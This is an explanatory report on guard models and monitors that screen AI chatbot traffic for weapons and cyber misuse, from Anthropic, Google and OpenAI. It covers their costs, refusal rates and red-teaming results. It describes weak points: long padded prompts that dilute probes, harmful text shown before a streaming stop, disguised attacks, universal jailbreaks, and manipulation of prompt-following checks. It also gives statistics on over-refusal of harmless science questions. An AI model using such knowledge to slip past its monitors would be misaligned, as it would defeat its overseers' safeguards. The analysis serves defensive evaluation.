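A Constitutional Classifier is a guard model trained on synthetic examples, which other models write by following a list of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. The constitution has separate sections for forbidden and allowed content. In the version for chemical weapons, allowed content includes school chemistry and gardening advice. It also includes phishing and insider trading, which this classifier should ignore because they are harmful but unrelated to chemistry.

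A Claude model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers made more examples by translating and rewording these. Adding examples of allowed content improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more ordinary users. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

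An input classifier read the request and an output classifier read the answer as the main model wrote it, and either could block independently. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading at once, but some harmful text could appear before the stop. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 answers to attacks. The system blocked 96.7% of the attacks, but in 117 of the blocked cases the user would already have seen harmful material. Counting those cases as misses raises the miss rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

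Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and earned $95,000 in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for a public product. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the later work, also mentions that a bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

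On a sample of prompts from the prototype's bounty, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. Safety training lowered this to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. These figures somewhat understate the benefit of safety training, because attackers who have to get past several defences will mostly submit prompts that the main model does not refuse.

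The practical version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers and limited the rules to chemical weapons. The main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute overhead was 23.7%.

The rise in refusals was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Given sampling error alone, the true rise could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The measurement also covers only the rules on chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider rules, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

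The classifiers blocked conversations about chemistry more often than average. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The main model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase in refusals. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% in the harder GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough at advanced chemistry to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

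Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead by applying Anthropic's list prices to 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 and $4. At those prices, the main model cost about 6.7 cents per exchange and the classifiers about 1.6 cents, or 23.8% as much, which is within a tenth of a percentage point of the published figure.

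The input classifier accounted for 97% of the classifiers' cost because it read the same long input as the main model. The overhead therefore depends heavily on how people use the chatbot. For a question of 100 tokens and an answer of 600, the overhead at the same prices is about 6%.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

To catch attacks that look harmless when the request or the answer is read alone, Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request first, as the input classifier did. Then, as the main model writes, it reads each new batch of tokens together with the request and the answer so far. It stores its earlier computations so that it does not reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

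The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers gave the existing input classifier, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer as well as the prompt. But the checks used 50% more compute than before, because the older design had used a smaller model to check the answers.

The system had fewer serious failures per attempt, and its refusal rate on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. A check with more context can better recognise both harmful and harmless exchanges, though differences in the traffic may also have contributed to the fall in refusals.

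### A cascade with newer guard models

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection. This also flagged many harmless exchanges, but the only effect was that the second stage read them too. This is the cascade calculated earlier, in which about 10% of traffic went on to a second stage that used three times as much compute per exchange, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total.

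The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and making the software more efficient. The updated second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. The approximate compute used by the two stages implies a factor of 2.3, so rounding or additional overhead must explain the difference. By either figure, the newer classifier saved more than the cascade did. A company that already runs an efficient guard model should therefore not expect a cascade of this kind to reduce its compute fivefold.

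### How the probe works

The main model has already processed the request and is computing the answer, so a separate first stage repeats much of its work. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways to avoid this repetition. They found that a linear probe detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. Using the probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the computation needed for checking by more than a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy. They had not tested the probe against attackers who could adapt to it.

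The probe in the 2026 system uses activations from every layer of the main model. After token t, it computes

pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ is the list of activations for token t. W contains one weight for each activation, so W·ψₜ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding a constant b gives the logit, zₜ = W·ψₜ + b, which can take any value. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 4 gives 98%, and a logit of −4 gives 2%.

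Training the probe sets only W and b and leaves the main model unchanged.

A single odd token can produce a very high logit in a harmless answer. To prevent this from triggering a flag, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over the last 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4, then without smoothing, the probe would put the probability of harm above 99.9%. Averaging the 16 logits gives −3.25, or a probability below 4%. A long run of suspicious tokens would still raise the average. In live use, the system calculates a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16.

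Training the probe to judge an unfinished answer is difficult because each training example has just one label for the whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges start harmlessly, and the same opening could also lead to a harmless answer. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to rate such an opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the positions by how suspicious the probe already finds them. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

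L = Σ wₜ·ℓₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

The penalty ℓₜ is −ln(p) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the smoothed probability at that position. The number τ controls how much more weight suspicious positions get, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose an exchange has only two positions, an opening with a smoothed logit of −4 and a later passage with a logit of 4. The opening gets 0.03% of the weight and the later passage gets the rest. If the exchange is harmful, scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the later passage's high logit produces a penalty of about 4, and training pushes that logit down. Penalizing confident false alarms suits a check that reads answers as they appear, because one at any point cuts off the rest of the answer.

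The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had not used in training. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer. When the researchers set the probe and the guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 to each flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe almost matched the guard model but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

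### Why the probe costs almost nothing

The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. The earlier figure of 377,000 operations per token is for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate guard model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. If the main model had twice as many layers, the guard model would still need over 10,000 times as many.

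The comparison counts only the probe's own arithmetic because the main model computes the activations anyway. The probe can also produce its score while the main model writes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a separate classifier reading the answer adds a delay of at least the time it needs to process the latest token. In a cascade, most users avoid that delay.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it reads, so developers have to train a new one for each new main model. They also need access to the model's internals. Anthropic and Google have this access to their own models, but a business that uses Claude through Anthropic's API does not.

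### Combining the probe with a guard model

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe improved the final decision as well as providing a first stage that needs little compute. They compared how different classifiers ranked the same attacks from least to most suspicious, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The Haiku 4.5 guard model's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with that of another guard model about a third its size.

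The probe and the two guard models were trained on the same kind of data, so differences in training examples are unlikely to explain the result. The probe may use information in the main model's activations that a guard model can't easily get from the text. However, this correlation is between suspicion scores, not between misses as in the earlier formula for two independent blockers, so it isn't enough to calculate the share of attacks that both checks would miss.

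The researchers tested this more directly by averaging the two classifiers' logits and measuring how many attacks succeeded. Combining the probe with the larger guard model worked better than combining the two guard models, and it used less compute. The researchers chose the best weights using the same test data, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights were already close to the best for the probe and the larger guard model.

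The final system uses the probe to screen every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_guard.

The probe keeps slightly more than half the influence on the final logit, whereas in an ordinary cascade the second stage would decide alone. Suppose the system refuses an exchange when the final logit is above 0, and the guard model gives a logit of −3, which indicates a harmless exchange. If the probe's logit is 2, the final logit is −0.25 and the exchange passes. If the probe's logit is 5, the final logit is 1.4 and the system refuses the exchange.

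From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without applying them to users. The rates given earlier, 5.5% of queries escalated and 0.05% flagged for refusal, come from this month and amount to one query flagged for every 110 escalated. A single probe with the same threshold would have flagged every escalated query for refusal.

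### Lower cost did not mean the fewest refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compare their three new designs with their own version of the original two-classifier system. They set that version's compute at 100 in the table, so a value of 3.5 means 3.5% of its compute, not 3.5% of the main model's.

| System | Main model in testing | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
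| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute figures agree with the reductions in the text. The drop from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4, from 27.8 to 3.5 is a factor of about 8, and from 150 to 3.5 is a factor of about 43. Anthropic's claim of a 40-fold reduction is based on the last figure, which is measured from the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used more compute than the original design it replaced, and compared with that design, the reduction is a factor of about 29.

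The system that uses the least compute would refuse about 500 of every million queries, compared with 360 for the two-stage cascade. A company may reasonably accept 140 more refusals per million to use an eighth of the compute. Those refusals may mostly affect scientists, since the probe was more likely than the guard models to flag harmless scientific requests.

The probe also may not have caused the increase. The rates come from different periods and different main models, and Claude's users may have asked different questions. The rates count all flagged queries, so they include correct refusals of harmful ones, although Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries".

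The 0.073% for the original design and the earlier rise of 0.38 points describe different versions of the system, and the thresholds probably explain much of the gap. For the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues allowed the false-positive rate on longer WildChat conversations to rise by up to 0.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues set their version to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. They also used a different output classifier and rules that covered more than chemical weapons. The 2025 figure is measured per conversation and the 2026 figure per query.

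When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described the classifiers, and by half since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%, both close to the rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade.

The newest system's apparent improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which is correct if the rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only 32% from the 0.073% in the table, and refusals rose by 39% compared with the two-stage cascade.

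According to Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, an error message interrupts the conversation when a user's message triggers Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters, which may sometimes flag normal content. The user can continue the conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic considers less risky. Anthropic later also used a fallback for Claude Fable 5.

### How strong the evidence on robustness is

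Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the system with the lowest compute overhead is also the most robust. Their main measure is serious failures per thousand red-teaming attempts. A serious failure is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

The table converts the rates to failures per million attempts and adds 95% confidence intervals. The intervals assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate for each system.

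| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. If the newest system were as easy to break as the oldest, a result at least this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. The result is consistent with anything from no improvement to a large one. If Anthropic continued testing and found five failures in a million attempts, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 12 per million, and the evidence for an improvement would be much stronger.

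The evidence is better for reading the request and answer together, the change that all three newer systems share. Combined, these systems had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original design. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. This is suggestive, but the grouping was not planned in advance.

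The uncertainty is larger than these calculations imply. Attempts are not independent, because one person can send thousands of them and improve with practice. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with scoring guides and raising the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the later tests harder for the classifiers, which would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. The main models differed too, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because the protection comes mainly from the classifiers.

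No participant in the bounty on the newest system found a way to get answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail, but such a method may still exist. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The low refusal rate and good red-teaming results also apply only when the classifiers are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August 2026. The test results don't cover those chats, though contractors may be less likely than the public to misuse a model.

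### Reconciling 24%, 5% and 1%

Anthropic's figure of about 1% is an estimate of the compute the new checks would add "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", although the company ran the shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 23.7% figure from 2025 was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4's list price per token was five times that of either Sonnet model, so some of the fall from 24% to 1% could come from using a more expensive main model in the newer estimate.

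The relative compute figures provide a check on the claim of roughly 1% that does not depend on Opus 4. If the original design still added 23.7%, a system that used 3.5% as much compute as that design would add about 0.8%, which supports the claim. The check is only approximate because the original design in the 2026 comparison had a smaller output classifier and protected a different model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, the same month as the paper on the new system. He wrote that the classifiers against biological weapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. Inference means running a trained model. The total includes the classifiers, so a 5% share means they add about 5.3% to the cost of running the model without them.

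Amodei does not name the models or the classifier version, but two explanations could plausibly reconcile the figures. Anthropic may still have been using older checks on some models, since the newest system had only just finished its shadow deployment. By the same rough calculation as before, the two-stage cascade would add 27.8% of 23.7%, or 6.6%, which is much closer to Amodei's figure. Alternatively, "some models" may refer to Anthropic's cheaper models, on which any given check has a larger overhead. Both explanations could be true.

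A company could also justify keeping the checks more easily at 1% than at 5%. Amodei writes that the classifiers reduce Anthropic's profit margins, and worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. If the newer design adds only 1%, a company that removed it would save much less.

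## Google's activation probes and OpenAI's safety reasoner

The second stage of Anthropic's newest cascade is a small guard model. Google and OpenAI have built cascades with larger models as the second stage. Google's cascade uses a general-purpose language model only when a probe's result is uncertain. OpenAI's cascade sends everything on a sensitive topic to a reasoning model, which works through a written policy before classifying it. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of total compute for this reasoning.

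### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026, tests ways to detect when users ask the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any check to identify, because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. The checks read only what the user sends, so they cannot catch harm that first appears in the answer.

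Google's probes read one layer from the middle of the main model, whereas Anthropic's probe reads every layer. Google's researchers trained their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, and a user can paste whole codebases around a single harmful sentence. To test this, the researchers surrounded harmful and harmless requests with public code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

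The simplest probe scores each token with a weighted sum, as Anthropic's does, but averages the scores over the whole prompt. If the 50 tokens of an attack each score 8 and all other tokens score −4, a 100-token prompt averages 2, which suggests harm. A 900,000-token prompt with the same attack averages −3.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt. The averaging probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

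An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others:

s = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ).

A small neural network turns the activations for token j into the list yⱼ. The learned list q then sets each token's weight, and v sets its score. If each attack token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the 50 attack tokens account for 89% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but less than 1% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones.

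Google's MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum. It has several sets of weights, keeps the highest token score from each and adds those scores together. Harmless text can no longer dilute an attack, but a long prompt offers more chances for a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million triggers the probe, the probe will flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. When the researchers switched a probe trained with attention to a maximum, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

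The design they selected for further tests combines the two ideas. It takes an attention-weighted average over each 10-token window and keeps the highest. Averaging reduces the influence of one odd token, and text outside a window doesn't affect that window's average. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a similar overall result but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

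The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It found probes that performed about as well as the selected one, and these also relied on maxima. The elaborate designs may be unnecessary where traffic resembles the training data. On public datasets where the test data resembled the training data, with another model, the plain attention probe did as well as any.

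### Combining false positives and misses in one score

A probe's threshold trades false positives against misses, so the researchers needed a single number to minimise. They used a weighted average of the error rates eᵢ on their test sets:

E = Σ wᵢ·eᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The score gives a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 to misses, and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A score of 2% is therefore not a 2% error rate.

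The weights apply to rates, not to individual requests, so a one-point rise in the false-positive rate counts ten times as much as a one-point rise in the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the rise in the false-positive rate affects about 10,000 times as many requests. At that base rate, one missed attack counts about as much as 1,000 wrongly flagged ordinary requests.

An earlier version of the score gave misses a weight of 1. With that weighting, the selected design flagged 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.7% under the final weights, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. The next table uses the final weights. The "rewritten" attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

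| Check | False positives: ordinary coding | False positives: security questions | False positives: long prompts | Misses: short attacks | Misses: long attacks | Misses: rewritten attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
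| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

Parts of the paper describe the best probes as outperforming the language models, but Flash and Pro both have lower error scores in its main results. Those scores are best used as a rough ranking, because applying the stated weights to all nine published error rates gives Flash about 3.1% instead of the reported 2.04%.

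Used alone, the selected probe would flag about 7,000 of every million harmless coding prompts, and Flash would flag about 3,000. Anthropic's newest system flagged about 500 of every million queries in production. The comparison is unfair to Google's checks because coding is closer to cyberattacks than most chatbot queries are. Even so, a company would probably not want the probe to block requests by itself at this threshold.

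All of these checks are weak against disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as Flash. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Handing uncertain cases to a language model

The cascade uses two thresholds. The system passes a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score falls between them, an ordinary Gemini model with no special training is prompted to judge whether the request is harmful. Unlike Anthropic's probe, Google's can therefore flag a request without a second check.

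The researchers found that the cascade scored better than Flash alone, but they plot the result without giving an exact figure, and the error bars are wide. The improvement is plausible because the probe is most reliable when its score is very high or very low. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash as the second stage at every cost level, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

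The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so almost all of the cascade's cost comes from the requests it escalates. The paper's figures are not quite consistent. It reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, which implies an escalation rate of about 2% if prompts are of similar length. According to the main text, the most accurate cascade escalates 8% of requests, which would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash, but an appendix puts the same cascade's rate at about 3%.

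These costs are relative to running Flash as a check on every request, not to running the main model. The researchers estimate that monitoring everything with a model as capable as the main one could double the total cost. If so, a cascade at one-fiftieth of the cost would add about 2% to the cost of running the main model, and one that escalated 8% of requests would add about 8%. These are rough upper estimates, because a check writes only a short verdict while the main model writes a full answer.

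According to the paper, its findings informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. It does not report the flag rate or delay in that deployment, or what happens to users whose requests the probes flag. For Google, this report therefore has only test data, or no data, on false positives and user experience.

### How OpenAI's safety reasoner works

A conventional guard model learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy the labellers followed, so it has to infer the rules from the differences between safe and unsafe examples. Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model, receives the policy as text along with the material to judge, and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding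 verdicts that matched those of human experts.

Running such a model on all traffic would be slow and expensive, so for biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to pick out material on the topic. It tunes them for high recall, the share of relevant material that a check catches (100% minus its miss rate). The biology classifier only has to recognise the topic, and Safety Reasoner makes the harder judgement, such as telling a vaccine researcher from a would-be attacker.

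Google's probe escalates only the requests that are hard for it to classify, while OpenAI's topic classifier escalates harmless biology requests as well as dangerous ones. A biology student's homework question can therefore trigger a full review that OpenAI has to pay for. The review usually ends in approval, so the student may never notice it.

OpenAI also released two open-weight models that work the same way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and the model the larger one was made from. The first column of results below comes from an internal test that gave each model several policies at once. The other two columns come from public datasets and show F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

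| Model | Several policies, all correct | OpenAI moderation data, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

An accuracy of 52% is better than it sounds, because an answer counts as correct only if the model applies every policy correctly. A model that was right 88% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right in only about 53% of cases if its errors were independent. The public results are more useful for a company choosing between the open models. The smaller model did at least as well as the larger one on both datasets, so the larger model's extra compute did not improve the results.

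OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. When a policy is stable and has plenty of examples, a conventional classifier may therefore be both more accurate and cheaper to run than a reasoning model.

Safety Reasoner is also limited by the time it takes to run. When a delay would be a problem, OpenAI sometimes runs it alongside the conversation and steps in if the check finds something unsafe. The user waits less but may see some harmful material before the check finishes.

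### What the extra compute buys

The main benefit is that OpenAI can change a policy by editing its text, which the company says takes less time than retraining a classifier. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. It could also quickly fix a rule that blocks too many harmless requests.

With a safety reasoner, a revision like the one Anthropic made to Fable 5's biology classifier would not require new training data or retraining, but people would still have to agree on the new rules and test them.

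A written policy also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Google's researchers can change the rules for their prompted language model in the same way, and they tried eight alternatives to their original instructions. None reduced both false positives and misses. Wording that reduced one generally increased the other, much as moving a threshold does.

The reasoner also writes an explanation of its decision. If it blocks a harmless question about vaccines, staff can read the reasoning and see whether the policy was too broad or the model misapplied it. They could learn much less from a conventional classifier's score of 0.93. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. An explanation can help staff find an error, but it is not a reliable record of why the model made its decision.

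A check that follows written instructions may also be open to manipulation by the text it reads. In one test, OpenAI measured how often models resisted a user message meant to make them write "access granted" against their instructions. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, and the model it was made from 64%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which the safeguard models are not intended for, so it does not show how often an attacker could manipulate one into not flagging a request.

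### The monitors in OpenAI's system cards

Since launching ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI has guarded against biological misuse with what it calls a two-tiered system, a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the system covers all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning version and checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. By July 2026, the same design also covered cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

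| System card | What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Topic classifier, biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning monitor, difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | Whole system, biology | 94.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 | Whole system, cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not given |

The GPT-5 figures come from tests for ChatGPT agent, which used the same monitors. Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80% for the whole system. Comparing this with the 94.8% in the later card isn't fair, because the test sets differ and the earlier test of the reasoning monitor deliberately included attacks that a previous version had missed.

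The two precision figures have different consequences for users. If the topic classifier mistakes a cooking question for biology, the question only gets an unnecessary review, but a mistake by the reasoning monitor can block a legitimate answer. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous material, and that the system will sometimes prevent safe uses.

Precision cannot be converted into a false-positive rate without knowing how much of the test set was harmful. If r is recall, P is precision and b is the harmful share, the false-positive rate is

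f = [b/(1 − b)]·r·(1 − P)/P.

For the reasoning monitor, this gives 46% if half of the test cases were harmful and 5% if a tenth were. Neither figure would apply to ordinary traffic, because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the test.

The GPT-5.6 card also gives separate recall figures for checks on prompts and on answers. In biology, these were 87.7% and 89.7%. If the overall figure counts an exchange as caught when either check flags it, overall recall would have been 98.7% had the two checks' errors been independent, but it was 94.8%. In cybersecurity, the checks on answers caught 79.8% alone, and adding the checks on prompts raised this only to 80.6%. The prompt checks may still be worthwhile because they can stop an exchange before the model writes anything.

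For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the larger models in that family, OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to help select material for the reasoning monitor. In higher-risk uses, the probes can also pause an answer that appears to be turning harmful while a separate check reviews it. If that check finds no harm, the answer continues, so the probe's false alarm causes a short wait instead of a refusal.

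OpenAI made its cybersecurity checks stricter at the same time, and they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity for GPT-5.6 Sol as for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can disrupt harmless users' work, though they can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

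The nearest published equivalent to a false-positive rate for biology comes from SecureBio, an outside tester. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 with the same kind of monitors, OpenAI reports that SecureBio found an 82.9% refusal rate on high-risk prompts and a 95.3% correct-answer rate on safe ones. The share of high-risk prompts that got an answer fell by half, from about 34% to 17%, while the share of safe prompts that did not get one rose from about 1% to 4.7%.

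The monitors probably do not account for the whole increase. When OpenAI tested the models without their surrounding checks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 2.2%. Trained-in safety also improved, as Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests, compared with 94.3% for Sol. SecureBio's figures measure the combined effect of the model and its monitors, which is what a biologist using the product would experience.

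### Why 16% and 1% are not comparable

OpenAI gives the 16% figure in a single sentence about "the fraction of total compute devoted to safety reasoning". It is the highest value across "some of our recent launches", and the company often applies its strictest policies at launch. It is not an average for ChatGPT or a lasting share of compute.

OpenAI does not define "total compute", but it most naturally means all the computation used to run the launched product, including its checks. "Safety reasoning" appears to mean the work of Safety Reasoner, and may exclude the small classifiers that select material for it. The term probably covers more than text, because Safety Reasoner also checks images and video from Sora 2 step by step as the models generate them.

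Anthropic's figure of about 1% covers only checks on text for a narrow class of content, whereas Safety Reasoner applies policies on several subjects.

Anthropic's percentage is also relative to the main model's compute alone, while OpenAI's is a share of total compute. If safety reasoning takes 16 of every 100 units of total compute, it adds 16 units to the other 84, an overhead of about 19%. Using the same base therefore widens the gap slightly. Most of the difference must come from what the companies check, how often they check it and how much computation each check uses.

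Under the cascade formula, OpenAI would have to review 38% of exchanges to reach 19% if each review by Safety Reasoner used half as much compute as the exchange it reviewed. That seems implausible for a chatbot that sends only biology and self-harm to the reasoner, unless many conversations trigger several reviews. It is more plausible for a video product in which the reasoner examines each output repeatedly.

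OpenAI's current share could be higher or lower. Probes may have reduced the compute needed to select material for review, but the company added another monitor with GPT-6 Astra. This monitor reads the reasoning and actions of agents that use tools, looking for agents acting outside their users' instructions. OpenAI says that it comes at "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a percentage.

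## A developer's pipeline built from ready-made guard models

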